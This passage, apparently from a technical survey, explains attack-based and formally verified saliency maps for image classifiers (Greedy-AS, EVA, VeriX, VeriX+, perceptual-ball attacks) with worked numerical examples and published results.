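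The sampling causes a related problem. If each of the 784 pixels has a 50% chance of being in a subset, almost every subset contains between 350 and 434 pixels. The first coefficients therefore show how much a pixel helps an attacker who can already change about half the image, though the map is supposed to identify a much smaller set. Choosing 39 pixels at once also ignores overlap among them, since some may help the attacker in the same way.

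Five thousand measurements are also few for estimating 784 coefficients, and an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 × 224 has 50,176 pixels. A regression cannot determine that many coefficients from 5,000 measurements without grouping the pixels or adding some constraint, and the published settings mention neither. The measurements are upper bounds from attacks, so any error in the attack also affects the coefficients.

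### Strokes that must stay and gaps that must stay empty

On MNIST, many saliency methods highlight mainly the white strokes of the digit, but the Greedy-AS maps also highlight black areas. Hsieh and colleagues show a 1 with marks in the empty space to its left, where extra white pixels could turn it into a 4 or a 7. On a 9, the map includes the lower part of the loop, without which the digit would look something like a 7. On a 2, the map highlights a stroke that would make the digit resemble a 7 if it went black, and gaps that would make it resemble a 0, an 8 or a 9 if they were filled in.

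These interpretations come from looking at the pictures. The algorithm finds pixels where a small change can alter the classification, and that change need not look like a recognisable stroke.

Doctors also distinguish between evidence from the presence of a symptom and evidence from its absence. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, the diagnosis is more likely to be flu than pneumonia. The fever is a pertinent positive, a symptom whose presence supports the diagnosis, and the lack of chills is a pertinent negative. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied both terms to neural networks.

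Their program runs a separate search for each. To find a pertinent negative, it looks for a small amount of brightness to add to the image that changes the class. It minimises

c × (penalty while the class is unchanged) + β‖d‖₁ + ‖d‖₂²,

where *d* is the added brightness and the L1 term keeps the number of altered pixels low. On one 3, the answer was a short horizontal line at the top that would make the classifier see a 5. On a 4, it was a line that would close the top and make a 9. To find a pertinent positive, the program looks for a small part of the digit's own brightness that still gets the original class when everything else is black.

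The search for pertinent negatives is thus an ordinary attack that may only brighten pixels. Hsieh and colleagues instead limit which pixels may change and let them get brighter or darker, so their map doesn't separate the two kinds of evidence. On a digit the viewer can still tell them apart, because a highlighted white pixel is part of a stroke and a highlighted black one is part of a gap. In a colour photograph, a pixel's colour doesn't show this difference. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the photograph's most common or median pixel value as "no signal", which brings back a baseline value.

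Some methods detect pertinent negatives only under certain scalings of the pixel values. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a class score back through the network to the pixels. In a ReLU network, this amounts to multiplying each pixel by its gradient, so a black background always scores zero if black is encoded as 0. Rescaling the images so that black has another value can give the background a nonzero score. Hsieh and colleagues use this to explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether the method finds pertinent negatives.

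Dhurandhar and colleagues also added an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild digits, to keep the explanations looking like real handwriting. For one image of a 2, the explanation produced without the autoencoder was a small part of the tail, which was enough for the classifier to recognise the digit. Adding the autoencoder produced a much thicker tail and more of the curve, with the same classifier confidence. They consider the fuller version easier to interpret. But the extra pixels weren't needed, so the smaller version better shows which pixels are enough for the classifier.

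On ImageNet, Hsieh and colleagues find that their maps concentrate on the object, such as the face of a Maltese dog. In a photograph of two Japanese spaniels, the map highlights only one. This would make sense under the anchor criterion if leaving one dog intact were enough to keep the prediction from changing.

### Asking why one class and not another

The ordinary restricted radius counts any change of class as a success. One map may therefore mix pixels that could turn a 7 into a 4 with pixels that could turn it into a 0. Hsieh and colleagues separate them by requiring the attack to reach a chosen class t:

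rₜ(S) = min ‖d‖, such that class(x + d) = t, and dᵢ = 0 for every pixel i outside S.

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. The ordinary radius of a set is its smallest targeted radius over all rival classes.

The map for why a 7 is not a 9 highlights the upper left, where extra white pixels would close a loop. For why the same 7 is not a 2, the map highlights the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would form the base of a 2. For why a 2 is not a 0, it highlights the gap on the left, which a stroke would close, and the tail on the right, which a 0 lacks. For why that 2 is not a 7, it highlights the lower left of the 2, which would have to go dark.

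Layer-wise relevance propagation gave almost the same map for the 2 whichever rival class was the target. The targeted maps are more specific, and an experimenter could test them by drawing in the indicated stroke and running the classifier again. The published examples are a few digits chosen to illustrate the method, and people already know how a 7 differs from a 9. A targeted map would be more useful for two classes whose difference nobody can describe in advance.

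### The cost of thousands of attacks

Hsieh and colleagues report that Greedy-AS took 13.6 seconds to find the top 20% of pixels in an MNIST digit and 136 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, while a gradient map took 0.005 and 0.024 seconds. The ImageNet time for Greedy-AS is surprisingly low. Four rounds of 5,000 subsets, with 100 steps per attack, require two million gradient computations even without the binary search. Finishing in 136 seconds would mean about 15,000 computations a second, far more than their graphics card could manage with a network of that kind, so the timed runs probably used settings that needed less computation.

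Fel and colleagues say that each explanation requires more than 50,000 attacks. In their tests, 100 ImageNet explanations took 180,056 seconds, or half an hour each, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats that timing. They also tried a variant that fixes the size of the change and measures how far a rival class can overtake the original one. Because this variant doesn't search for the radius, it took only four and a half minutes per photograph, but it did worse on the attack criterion. EVA, their method based on bounds instead of attacks, took about a minute.

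Pairing every random subset with its complement might help. Liu and colleagues found that this made their estimates of Banzhaf values more accurate for the same number of measurements. They tested problems with up to 241 features and didn't try restricted radii. In their main comparison they used 20 measurements per feature, which for an MNIST digit would be 15,680 per round, three times as many as Greedy-AS takes. Their results may therefore be more useful for making the maps reliable than for reducing the computation they need.

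Other recent work fixes the size of the change in advance, which avoids measuring radii for thousands of sets. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) concerns sets of pixels that meet a strict form of the anchor criterion, under which no change of up to the given size to the other pixels can alter the predicted class while the set stays fixed. The simplest algorithms for finding such a set go through the pixels one at a time.

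*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) fixes the size of the change and the rival class. It starts from an existing ranking of the pixels and uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can vary together before a verifier can no longer rule out a switch to the rival class. For 784 pixels this takes about ten calls to the verifier, though each call may be far slower than an attack. The result also depends on the initial ranking.

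## The case for proving which pixels cannot change the prediction

An attack-based map leaves a region dark when attacks on it fail, but attacks can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Some researchers therefore argue that a pixel should be called irrelevant only if a verifier has proved that no change to it, within a stated perturbation set, can alter the class.

Testing more altered images cannot replace a proof, because there are too many to test them all. Fel and colleagues point out that an image cut into just 64 segments, each either visible or masked, has more than 10¹⁹ versions.

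There is also evidence that explanations without proofs can fail badly. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) tested Anchors, a program that uses random sampling to find part of an image that is almost always enough for the prediction. They kept the part Anchors chose and replaced the rest with other images from the same dataset. The predicted class stayed the same through 1,000 replacements for only 37 of 100 explanations of MNIST digits and 15 of 100 explanations of traffic signs. The classifier labelled one altered "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. However, these replacements change the image far more than the few per cent of brightness that the proofs in *VeriX* cover.

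### Bounding the worst case with EVA

Fel and colleagues' program, EVA, looks at how badly the prediction could fail anywhere in a perturbation set B. They define the "adversarial overlap" as the most by which a rival class can outscore the predicted class c:

overlap(B) = max [score of c′ at x + d − score of c at x + d], over all changes d in B and all rival classes c′.

The overlap is the worst-case margin with its sign reversed, so a negative overlap means that no allowed change can alter the class. The exact value is too hard to compute for most networks, so EVA computes an upper bound by working out the range of values each layer can produce.

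A network with two hidden units can show how this works. Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and each may move up or down by 0.2. The first unit outputs the predicted class's score, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the second outputs the rival's score, ReLU(x₁). The inputs to both units stay positive, so the units output them unchanged, and the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ = x₂. The first pixel therefore has no effect on the margin, which is smallest, at 0.3, when the second pixel falls to 0.3.

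Interval bound propagation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. With both pixels between 0.3 and 0.7, the first unit lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. This lower bound is valid but too low to prove that the class cannot change. The margin can't actually reach −0.1, because the first pixel would have to be 0.3 for one unit and 0.7 for the other at the same time.

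Linear bound propagation carries formulas forward instead of numbers. When it subtracts one score from the other, x₁ cancels and the bound is 0.3, which proves that the class is safe. If a ReLU's input could have either sign, the method replaces the ReLU with two straight lines, one above its true output and one below. For an input between −0.1 and 0.3, the upper line rises from 0 to 0.3, so at an input of 0 it allows an output of 0.075 when the true output is 0. In a deep network, these errors accumulate across layers.

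EVA scores a group of pixels by computing two bounds on the overlap, one with every pixel free to change and one with the group held fixed, and taking the difference between them. The table shows this calculation for the two-pixel example.

| | Exact worst case | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin, both pixels free | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Lowest margin, pixel 1 frozen | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lowest margin, pixel 2 frozen | 0.5 | 0.1 |
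| EVA score of pixel 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| EVA score of pixel 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With interval bounds, the pixel that has no effect gets the higher score. Freezing it makes the bound less pessimistic, which EVA counts as importance. Both bounds are guaranteed, but the difference between them can be higher or lower than the true difference. The published formula also bounds the two classes' scores separately, so it would make this mistake even with perfect bounds on each score. Directly bounding the difference between the two classes' scores avoids the mistake in this example.

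Tighter bounds helped in practice, though not always. On MNIST, the average bound on the overlap fell from 4.58 with intervals to 1.55 with a combination of three methods, and the maps improved on all four of Fel and colleagues' tests. But one linear method lowered the bound to 2.66 without improving any of the test results.

EVA also scores a region by holding its pixels fixed and letting all the others change, so it never tests whether changing that region alone could alter the class. On MNIST, Fel and colleagues let each pixel change by 0.5. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this is enough to turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, so no classifier could keep its prediction for all of them. A low score at this radius means that the region contributes little to the worst failure the program can't rule out, but it doesn't prove that the region is irrelevant.

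EVA has practical advantages over the attack-based maps. Fel and colleagues divide the image into a 12 × 12 grid, so a map needs one bound for the whole image and one for each of the 144 cells. On MNIST, EVA was about 260 times faster than Greedy-AS. They can also allow only brightening or only darkening, and choose a rival class. For a 4 with 9 as the rival, the map then shows separately where adding ink and where removing ink would move the prediction toward 9.

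### What EVA's guarantees cover

Bound propagation did not scale to ImageNet networks, so Fel and colleagues combine it with sampling for those networks. They run randomly altered images through the first part of the network and record the lowest and highest value of each unit at an intermediate layer. They then apply bound propagation to the rest of the network, which covers all values within those ranges.

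They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee, since an image outside the sample may push a unit beyond its recorded range. For VGG-16, they placed the split at the second-to-last layer, so random sampling replaced proof for nearly the whole network. The result can also be too conservative, because the recorded ranges allow combinations of values that no image produces.

Fel and colleagues also prove a theorem that links EVA to the attack criterion, under which the top pixels of a good map have a small restricted radius. They assume that the image has a single closest adversarial example and set the ball's radius to the distance to that example. Each pixel that the example alters gets a positive score, because freezing that pixel rules out the example. All other pixels score zero, because freezing them does not. If the example alters *k* pixels, these are the top *k* pixels of the map,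 and their restricted radius equals the robustness radius of the whole image, which is the smallest restricted radius any set of pixels can have.

The proof uses exact worst cases rather than the bounds EVA computes, so it does not rule out the mistake in the two-pixel example. It also assumes that the image has a single closest adversarial example, which is hard to satisfy. In L-infinity, the norm used in the experiments, distance is the largest change to any one pixel, so smaller changes to other pixels do not increase it. If even one pixel has no effect on the scores, it can take many values without increasing the distance, and the image then has many closest adversarial examples.

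If a linear classifier gives every pixel nonzero weight, the closest example in L-infinity is normally unique, but it changes every pixel. The theorem then implies only that the whole image is the best set of its size, which is trivial. The theorem is more useful in L1, where the closest example for a linear classifier usually changes a single pixel.

### VeriX and the order of the pixels

VeriX, a program by Wu, Wu and Barrett, looks for a set of pixels that meets the strict form of the anchor criterion. If those pixels stay fixed, no changes to the other pixels within a chosen limit can alter the class.

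1. Rank the pixels by how much the classifier's confidence falls when each one alone turns black or has its brightness inverted. Start with the pixel that matters least.
2. Let this pixel vary together with all the pixels already freed, hold the rest fixed, and run a verifier.
3. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, free the pixel permanently. Otherwise, keep it fixed.
4. Move on to the next pixel.

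Suppose an image has four pixels, A, B, C and D, and a margin of 4.5. Within the allowed limit, changing A can lower the margin by at most 1, B by 2, C by 3 and D by 4, and these effects add up.

| Pixel | Already free | Largest fall in the margin if it joins them | Can the class change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | No | Free |
| B | A | 3 | No | Free |
| C | A and B | 6 | Yes | Keep |
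| D | A and B | 7 | Yes | Keep |

VeriX keeps C and D. The verifier has to test the free pixels together. None of the four pixels can change the class alone, so testing each one separately would wrongly free all four, which together can lower the margin by 10.

The result is minimal, meaning that if any kept pixel were also freed, the prediction could change. VeriX keeps C because freeing it alongside A and B would allow the class to change. Freeing more pixels later can only make that change easier, so C must still be kept at the end.

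A minimal set need not be the smallest one. If VeriX visits the pixels in reverse order, it frees D first. It must then keep C, B and A, because each of them together with D could lower the margin by 7, 6 and 5 respectively. The resulting set is also minimal, but it has three pixels instead of two.

In the reverse order, D, the pixel that can do the most damage, ends up in the group that Wu, Wu and Barrett call "irrelevant". The proof is correct, but it applies to the free pixels as a group while the others stay fixed. It does not show that D has no influence on the prediction, though a viewer who sees D left dark on a map could easily think it has none.

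Visiting the least damaging pixels first gives the smallest set in this example because the effects add up. In a deep network, pixels can interact. Suppose the class changes only if A changes along with at least one of B, C and D. Keeping A fixed would be enough, but if VeriX visits A first, it frees A and has to keep the other three fixed. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that even for networks that just add up functions of a few features each, finding the smallest set is at least as hard as a search in which checking each candidate is NP-hard.

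The ranking in step 1 also depends on a baseline value. The choice of baseline can change which pixels VeriX keeps, but not whether the proof is valid. MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so Wu, Wu and Barrett inverted the pixels instead of blacking them out.

When the verifier finds that the class can change, VeriX keeps the pixel, and the verifier returns as evidence an altered image, or adversarial example, for that pixel. For a handwritten 1, Wu, Wu and Barrett used these examples to show which pixels rule out an 8, which a 5 and which a 2. If the verifier runs out of time, VeriX keeps the pixel without such evidence. The guarantee for the free pixels still holds, but the kept set may no longer be minimal.

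### Sizes, times and the improvements in VeriX+

On a small MNIST network, with changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, VeriX kept an average of 180.6 of the 784 pixels and took nearly three minutes per digit. When it visited the pixels in random order, it kept an average of 294.2. Anchors and LIME took 9 to 13 seconds per digit but kept more than 430 pixels, with no guarantee that the others could not change the prediction.

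Wu, Wu and Barrett also tried VeriX on a network that uses a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway. VeriX kept much of the centre line and, in some pictures, part of the bottom middle. The researchers suggest that the network checks this area for the line's absence as well as its presence. Because the network outputs a number instead of a class, the proof shows that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance when brightness changes modestly everywhere else in the picture, a guarantee that a safety engineer could use directly.

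*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an improved program, VeriX+. To rank the pixels, it varies each one in turn within the allowed limit and uses bound propagation to compute how low the predicted class's score could fall. The ranking is therefore based on the kind of changes that the proof will cover. VeriX+ also tests large batches of pixels together and splits a batch in half only when the verifier cannot prove that the prediction would stay the same. For a given order, this gives the same set of pixels as testing them one at a time, usually with far fewer calls to the verifier.

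The table shows averages over the first 100 test images, excluding those whose class no allowed change could alter. The allowed changes were up to 5% for MNIST and 1% for the other datasets.

| Network | VeriX: pixels kept | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 |
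| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 614.9 | 333.6 | 149.7 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 438.0 | 465.8 | 238.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617.0 | 553.5 | 371.1 |

An alternative way of splitting the batches, adapted from an older algorithm called QuickXplain, can find slightly smaller sets but takes longer.

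The sets of fixed pixels remain large. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, VeriX+ keeps more than half of the 1,024 pixels fixed to guard against changes of only 1% in the others. A set that large gives little indication of where in the picture the evidence lies.

For one 30 mph sign, VeriX kept 276 pixels, many of them in the background, while VeriX+ kept 117, mostly around the number. Wu, Li and colleagues say the second explanation makes more sense. But both explanations came from the same kind of proof, and the main difference was the order in which the programs visited the pixels, so the second explanation is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

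Wu, Li and colleagues found that the size of the set can help detect wrong predictions. On the fully connected MNIST network, VeriX+ kept 177 pixels on average when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier given the set's size and the network's confidence could tell correct MNIST predictions from wrong ones 82% of the time. The set's size probably reflects how close the image is to another class more than which pixels matter, because few pixels can vary safely when the margin is small.

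### Sets that protect the class and sets that change it

Logicians call a minimal set of this kind an abductive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proposed computing such sets for neural networks in 2019. They let the free features take any value, and could handle only very simple networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that distinguished two digits. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) sets out the theory for free features that may move only a limited distance, the version VeriX computes. Any program that can decide whether an adversarial example exists within that distance can then do the checking.

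A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of pixels that can change the class when all other pixels stay fixed. The four-pixel example has four contrastive explanations: {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}. Each pair can lower the margin by at least 5, which is enough to eliminate the margin. The example also has three abductive explanations: {C, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, C}.

Each abductive explanation includes at least one pixel from every contrastive explanation. If it missed one entirely, all the pixels in that contrastive explanation would be free to vary, which could change the class. The explanations of one kind are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one pixel with every explanation of the other kind. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this duality still holds when the changes have a limited size.

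According to *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), the duality is the basis of the algorithms that list all the explanations for a prediction, since each set of one kind narrows the search for the other. The duality also connects these sets to robustness radii. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a contrastive explanation with a given number of features guarantees an adversarial example at that L0 distance. If pixels may take any legal value, the size of the smallest contrastive explanation is the L0 robustness radius, which L0-TRE searches for.

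A saliency map needs a score for each pixel, which a list of sets does not provide. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes scoring each feature by the proportion of abductive explanations that contain it. In the four-pixel example, A appears in one of the three explanations and scores 1/3, while B, C and D each appear in two and score 2/3.

This removes the dependence on the visiting order because it uses every minimal set, not just the first one found. The automata paper calls the result an "unbiased" measure of influence. But in the example, the count gives B and D the same score, although D can lower the margin by twice as much. The count depends on how much a pixel can lower the margin only where this changes which sets are minimal.

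A weighted version divides each set's contribution by its size, so appearing in a small set counts for more. The scores become 1/9 for A, 5/18 for B and C, and 1/3 for D. D now ranks highest, but B and C still tie. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) identifies the unweighted and weighted scores as the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, which, like the Banzhaf value behind Greedy-AS, come from the study of voting power. Choosing between them requires deciding what importance means, which cannot be done with a verifier.

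*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* also reports that LIME and another widely used method, SHAP, often fail to recover the "real" attribution. The paper uses its own score as the "real" attribution, so the result shows that the methods measure different things and is not independent evidence that the new score is more faithful.

The number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, so listing them all is rarely possible for an image. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) proposes estimates that a user can read at any point in the search. These estimates depend on which sets the search has found so far, so some of the dependence on order may return.

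### How large a network verifiers can handle

*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey of the field, describes computing one distance-restricted explanation as about as hard as deciding adversarial robustness, apart from the effect of the number of features. This exception matters for images because the simplest algorithm calls the verifier once for every pixel. Researchers have tried to make each call faster, make fewer calls, and get more from calls that time out.

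Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, make the network smaller. Their program merges units that behave alike and replaces exact outputs with ranges wide enough to contain the original network's outputs. If fixing a set of pixels guarantees the prediction on the reduced network, it also guarantees the prediction on the original. If the proof fails, the guarantee may still hold on the original network, so the program gradually enlarges the reduced network and tries again. The set of fixed pixels shrinks as the network grows, and a user can stop once the set is small enough.

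*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. It uses linear bounds to reduce the network to something like the four-pixel example, with a bound on the margin and a worst-case fall in the margin for each pixel. For every rival class, the freed pixels' falls must add up to no more than the margin. *FAME* searches for the largest group of pixels that meets these limits, tightens the bounds and repeats, then tests the remaining pixels one by one.

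This removes the need to choose the order in which to visit the batches. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing in advance which pixels are important. They criticise hybrids of formal and statistical methods, such as EVA, for often losing the mathematical properties of an explanation. Their own sets are minimal only relative to the linear bounds, so they use attacks and, if needed, a run of VeriX+ to measure how much smaller a truly minimal set could be. They report the first explanations of this kind on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier.

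*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* gives the most detailed figures for a large network. Its program, FaVeX, reuses work from one verifier call in the next, starts each new attack from the previous attack's best attempt, and varies only the newly freed pixels. On networks with 20 or 100 ReLUs, this approach was up to 16 times faster than the batch testing used in VeriX+. The largest network tested has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters.

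On that network, computing a standard explanation took about four hours for an MNIST digit and seven for a CIFAR-10 photograph. For MNIST, with changes of up to 0.25, the explanation kept 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier could not reach a decision on any of the kept pixels, so the explanation showed which other pixels could vary without changing the prediction but gave no evidence that any particular kept pixel mattered.

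The paper solves this by letting undecided pixels vary while the program tests the remaining ones. With more pixels free, adversarial examples are easier to find. The program kept about as many pixels as before, 457, but it now found adversarial examples for 207 of them, and the time fell to 74 minutes. For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255, it kept 733 of 1,024 pixels, found adversarial examples for 467 and took 109 minutes. The user still has to fix the undecided pixels too to protect the prediction. These averages come from only three images per collection, and the network had been trained to be easier to verify.

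Two papers from 2026 avoid much of the computation by changing the classifier. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the results, so a verifier can bound each feature's effect separately, as in the four-pixel example. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this to reduce the number of verifier calls from at least one per feature to a number that grows logarithmically with the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* extends the approach to models that include interactions between features. Both papers note that verifiers still cannot handle state-of-the-art networks. Additive models also suit tabular data better than photographs, where a single pixel means little without its neighbours.

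## The case for restricting the changes or training a robust model first

Even the exact nearest adversarial example may explain very little. For an ordinary network trained on photographs, the smallest change that alters the class is usually noise spread over the whole picture, too faint for people to see. Some researchers therefore restrict the changes the search may use. Others first train a network that small changes cannot easily fool, then compute the map for it.

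### Why the smallest change looks like noise

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough. An adversarial example fits this definition because it is the closest image that the classifier puts in another class. But a viewer learns almost nothing from a photograph with invisible noise added, whereas the bank's explanation is useful to the applicant.

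Elliott and colleagues consider two reasons for this difference. One is the number of pixels. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a linear classifier gives each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting every value by 0.001 in the harmful direction, a change nobody could see, lowers the margin by about 1.5. The other reason is amplification. If each of ten layers doubles a change in some direction, the change is 1,024 times larger after the tenth. An attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it uses such directions whether or not they relate to the object.

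Their remedy targets amplification. They search for the change *d* that minimises

(margin(x + d) − T)² + λ‖d‖₂² + λ′ Σ ‖hₗ(x + d) − hₗ(x)‖₂²,

where T is a negative target for the margin, hₗ is the output of hidden layer l, and the sum covers a chosen set of layers. The first two terms make up an ordinary attack. The last penalises changes that greatly alter the network's internal activity, which keeps the altered image inside a ball measured in hidden-layer outputs (the "perceptual ball"). For most of the experiments they set λ to 1 and λ′ to 10,000.

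A classifier with two input pixels shows what the penalty does. Suppose one hidden unit outputs ten times pixel 1 and another outputs pixel 2 unchanged. The margin is the first unit's output plus twice the second's, minus a constant chosen so that the margin starts at 1. The table gives the optimal change for bringing the margin to zero.

| | Ordinary attack | With the hidden-layer penalty |
|---|---|---|
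| Reduction in pixel 1 | 0.096 | 0.02 |
| Reduction in pixel 2 | 0.019 | 0.40 |
| L2 size of the change | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The ordinary attack mostly changes pixel 1, because the network amplifies it tenfold. The penalty discourages this, so the search changes pixel 2 instead and needs a change four times as large. This reverses the ranking of the two pixels. The constrained map almost leaves out pixel 1, even though the prediction is easiest to overturn there. The size of the constrained change is still an upper bound on the robustness radius, but a loose one.

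### Do the constrained changes fall on the object?

To make a saliency map, Elliott and colleagues averaged the squared change over the three colour channels at each pixel and blurred the result. They tested whether the bright areas coincided with the labelled object in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They drew a box around the largest bright region and counted it as correct if it overlapped enough with a box drawn by a person. The table shows the error rates on a 19-layer network, using the best way of setting the brightness threshold for each method.

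| Map | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 46% |
| Attack with the hidden-layer penalty | 43% |
| Attack with the penalty, multiplied by the gradient | 41% |
| Integrated gradients | 44% |
| Grad-CAM | 48% |

The penalty improved the result by three percentage points, or about 60 photographs. More surprisingly, the ordinary attack did slightly better than Grad-CAM. Its noise may be invisible, but after blurring, it was concentrated on the object often enough to locate it. Ordinary adversarial examples therefore do explain something, at least about where the network is sensitive.

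Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise by measuring localisation on the first 1,000 of these photographs, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new ones. Choosing layers by localisation also favours plausible maps over faithful ones.

A separate test on a different network and dataset measured how often the brightest point of the map fell on the object. The penalty raised this rate from 81.2% to 85.1%, and from 62.9% to 69.0% on harder pictures with small objects and distractions.

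The constrained changes are still imperceptible. Elliott and colleagues conclude that both of their reasons are partly right, because many tiny changes can add up even when the network cannot amplify them much. The method shows where the altered pixels are, but it doesn't provide an image equivalent of the bank's explanation, because a person looking at the altered photograph still can't see what is different.

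### Smooth masks

Another way to rule out scattered noise is to search for a region to hide. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) describes two such methods. Meaningful Perturbation, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2017, looks for the smallest blurred mask that lowers the classifier's confidence as far as possible. A blurred mask cannot pick out isolated pixels, but the result is sensitive to the settings. Fong and colleagues therefore proposed Extremal Perturbation in 2019, which controls the size of the highlighted region. It averages the maps for four sizes, each of which requires a separate search.

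These masks find a region whose removal hurts the prediction, and removal again requires a baseline value to replace the pixels. The perceptual-ball attack needs no baseline because it can raise or lower each pixel's value. The published comparisons don't clearly favour either approach. In the tests by Elliott and colleagues, Extremal Perturbation had the highest localisation error of any method, at 52%, but its brightest point fell on the object 88.0% of the time, more often than the perceptual-ball attack's did. A mask may find the middle of an object well but trace its extent poorly.

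### Alignment between the gradient and the image

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by altering training images to fool it and teaching it to classify them correctly. Its gradient maps then look much cleaner than usual, and often show recognisable parts of the object. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) traced this to a simple geometrical fact about linear classifiers.

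Suppose a classifier computes the score ⟨x, z⟩, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. As in the three-pixel example, the L2 robustness radius is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector z, because a change shifts the score most when it points along z:

ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos δ|,

where δ is the angle between the image and the weights. The weights are also the gradient, so the same formula measures how closely the gradient map resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment. For a linear classifier of this kind, a larger radius at a given image necessarily means a gradient map that looks more like it.

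The equality fails once the classifier adds a constant. In the three-pixel example with weights (3, 4, 0) and pixel values (0.8, 0.9, 0.5), the radius is 0.4 when the constant is −4 and 1 when it is −1, but the alignment is 6/5 = 1.2 in both cases. The alignment also depends on how the pixels are encoded. If we subtract 0.5 from every pixel and adjust the constant to compensate, the classifier gives the same answers with the same radius, but the alignment falls to 0.5.

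Many ReLU networks would satisfy a version of the equality if they had no constant terms. To see how well it held for ordinary networks, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and seven versions of ResNet50 on ImageNet, varying the strength of a penalty on the gradient of the training error. This penalty makes a network more robust without adversarial training. They then generated 1,000 adversarial examples for each network.

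On ImageNet, networks with a larger median radius also had a larger median alignment, while on MNIST the alignment rose with the radius at first and then levelled off. For individual MNIST digits, alignment and radius were highly correlated, but for individual ImageNet photographs there was no visible correlation. A clear gradient map for a photograph therefore does not establish that the network is robust on it.

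The increase in alignment on ImageNet is also weaker evidence of resemblance than it sounds, because alignment uses an absolute value, so a gradient that looks like the photographic negative counts as much as one that looks like the photograph. Etmann and colleagues found that the median before taking the absolute value was close to zero, so positive and negative values were about equally common. The spread of these values grew with robustness. Even perfect alignment would not establish faithfulness, since an exact copy of the photograph has the highest possible alignment whatever the network relies on.

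### Maps from the nearest boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) uses the boundary between classes to explain why robust models give clearer maps. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, and the gradient at every image is perpendicular to it. Wang and colleagues regard this direction, the boundary's normal vector, as the only faithful explanation of such a classifier.

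The boundary of a ReLU network consists of many flat pieces. If some units switch on or off between the image and the nearest piece, the gradient at the image is normal to an imaginary extension of the boundary, in a place where the network may have no boundary at all. Wang and colleagues therefore propose two maps that start from the nearest adversarial example their attacks can find:

- **Boundary-based Saliency Map.** Compute the gradient at the adversarial example instead of at the original image.
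- **Boundary-based Integrated Gradients.** Average the gradients along the straight line from the adversarial example to the image, and multiply each pixel's average by the difference between its two values. The scores add up to the rise in the predicted class's score along the line. The adversarial example takes the place of the black image that integrated gradients commonly uses as a baseline.

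The published definitions use only the predicted class's score, but the normal to the decision boundary is the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores. Like the original gradient maps, these maps can therefore miss pixels that affect only the rival class's score.

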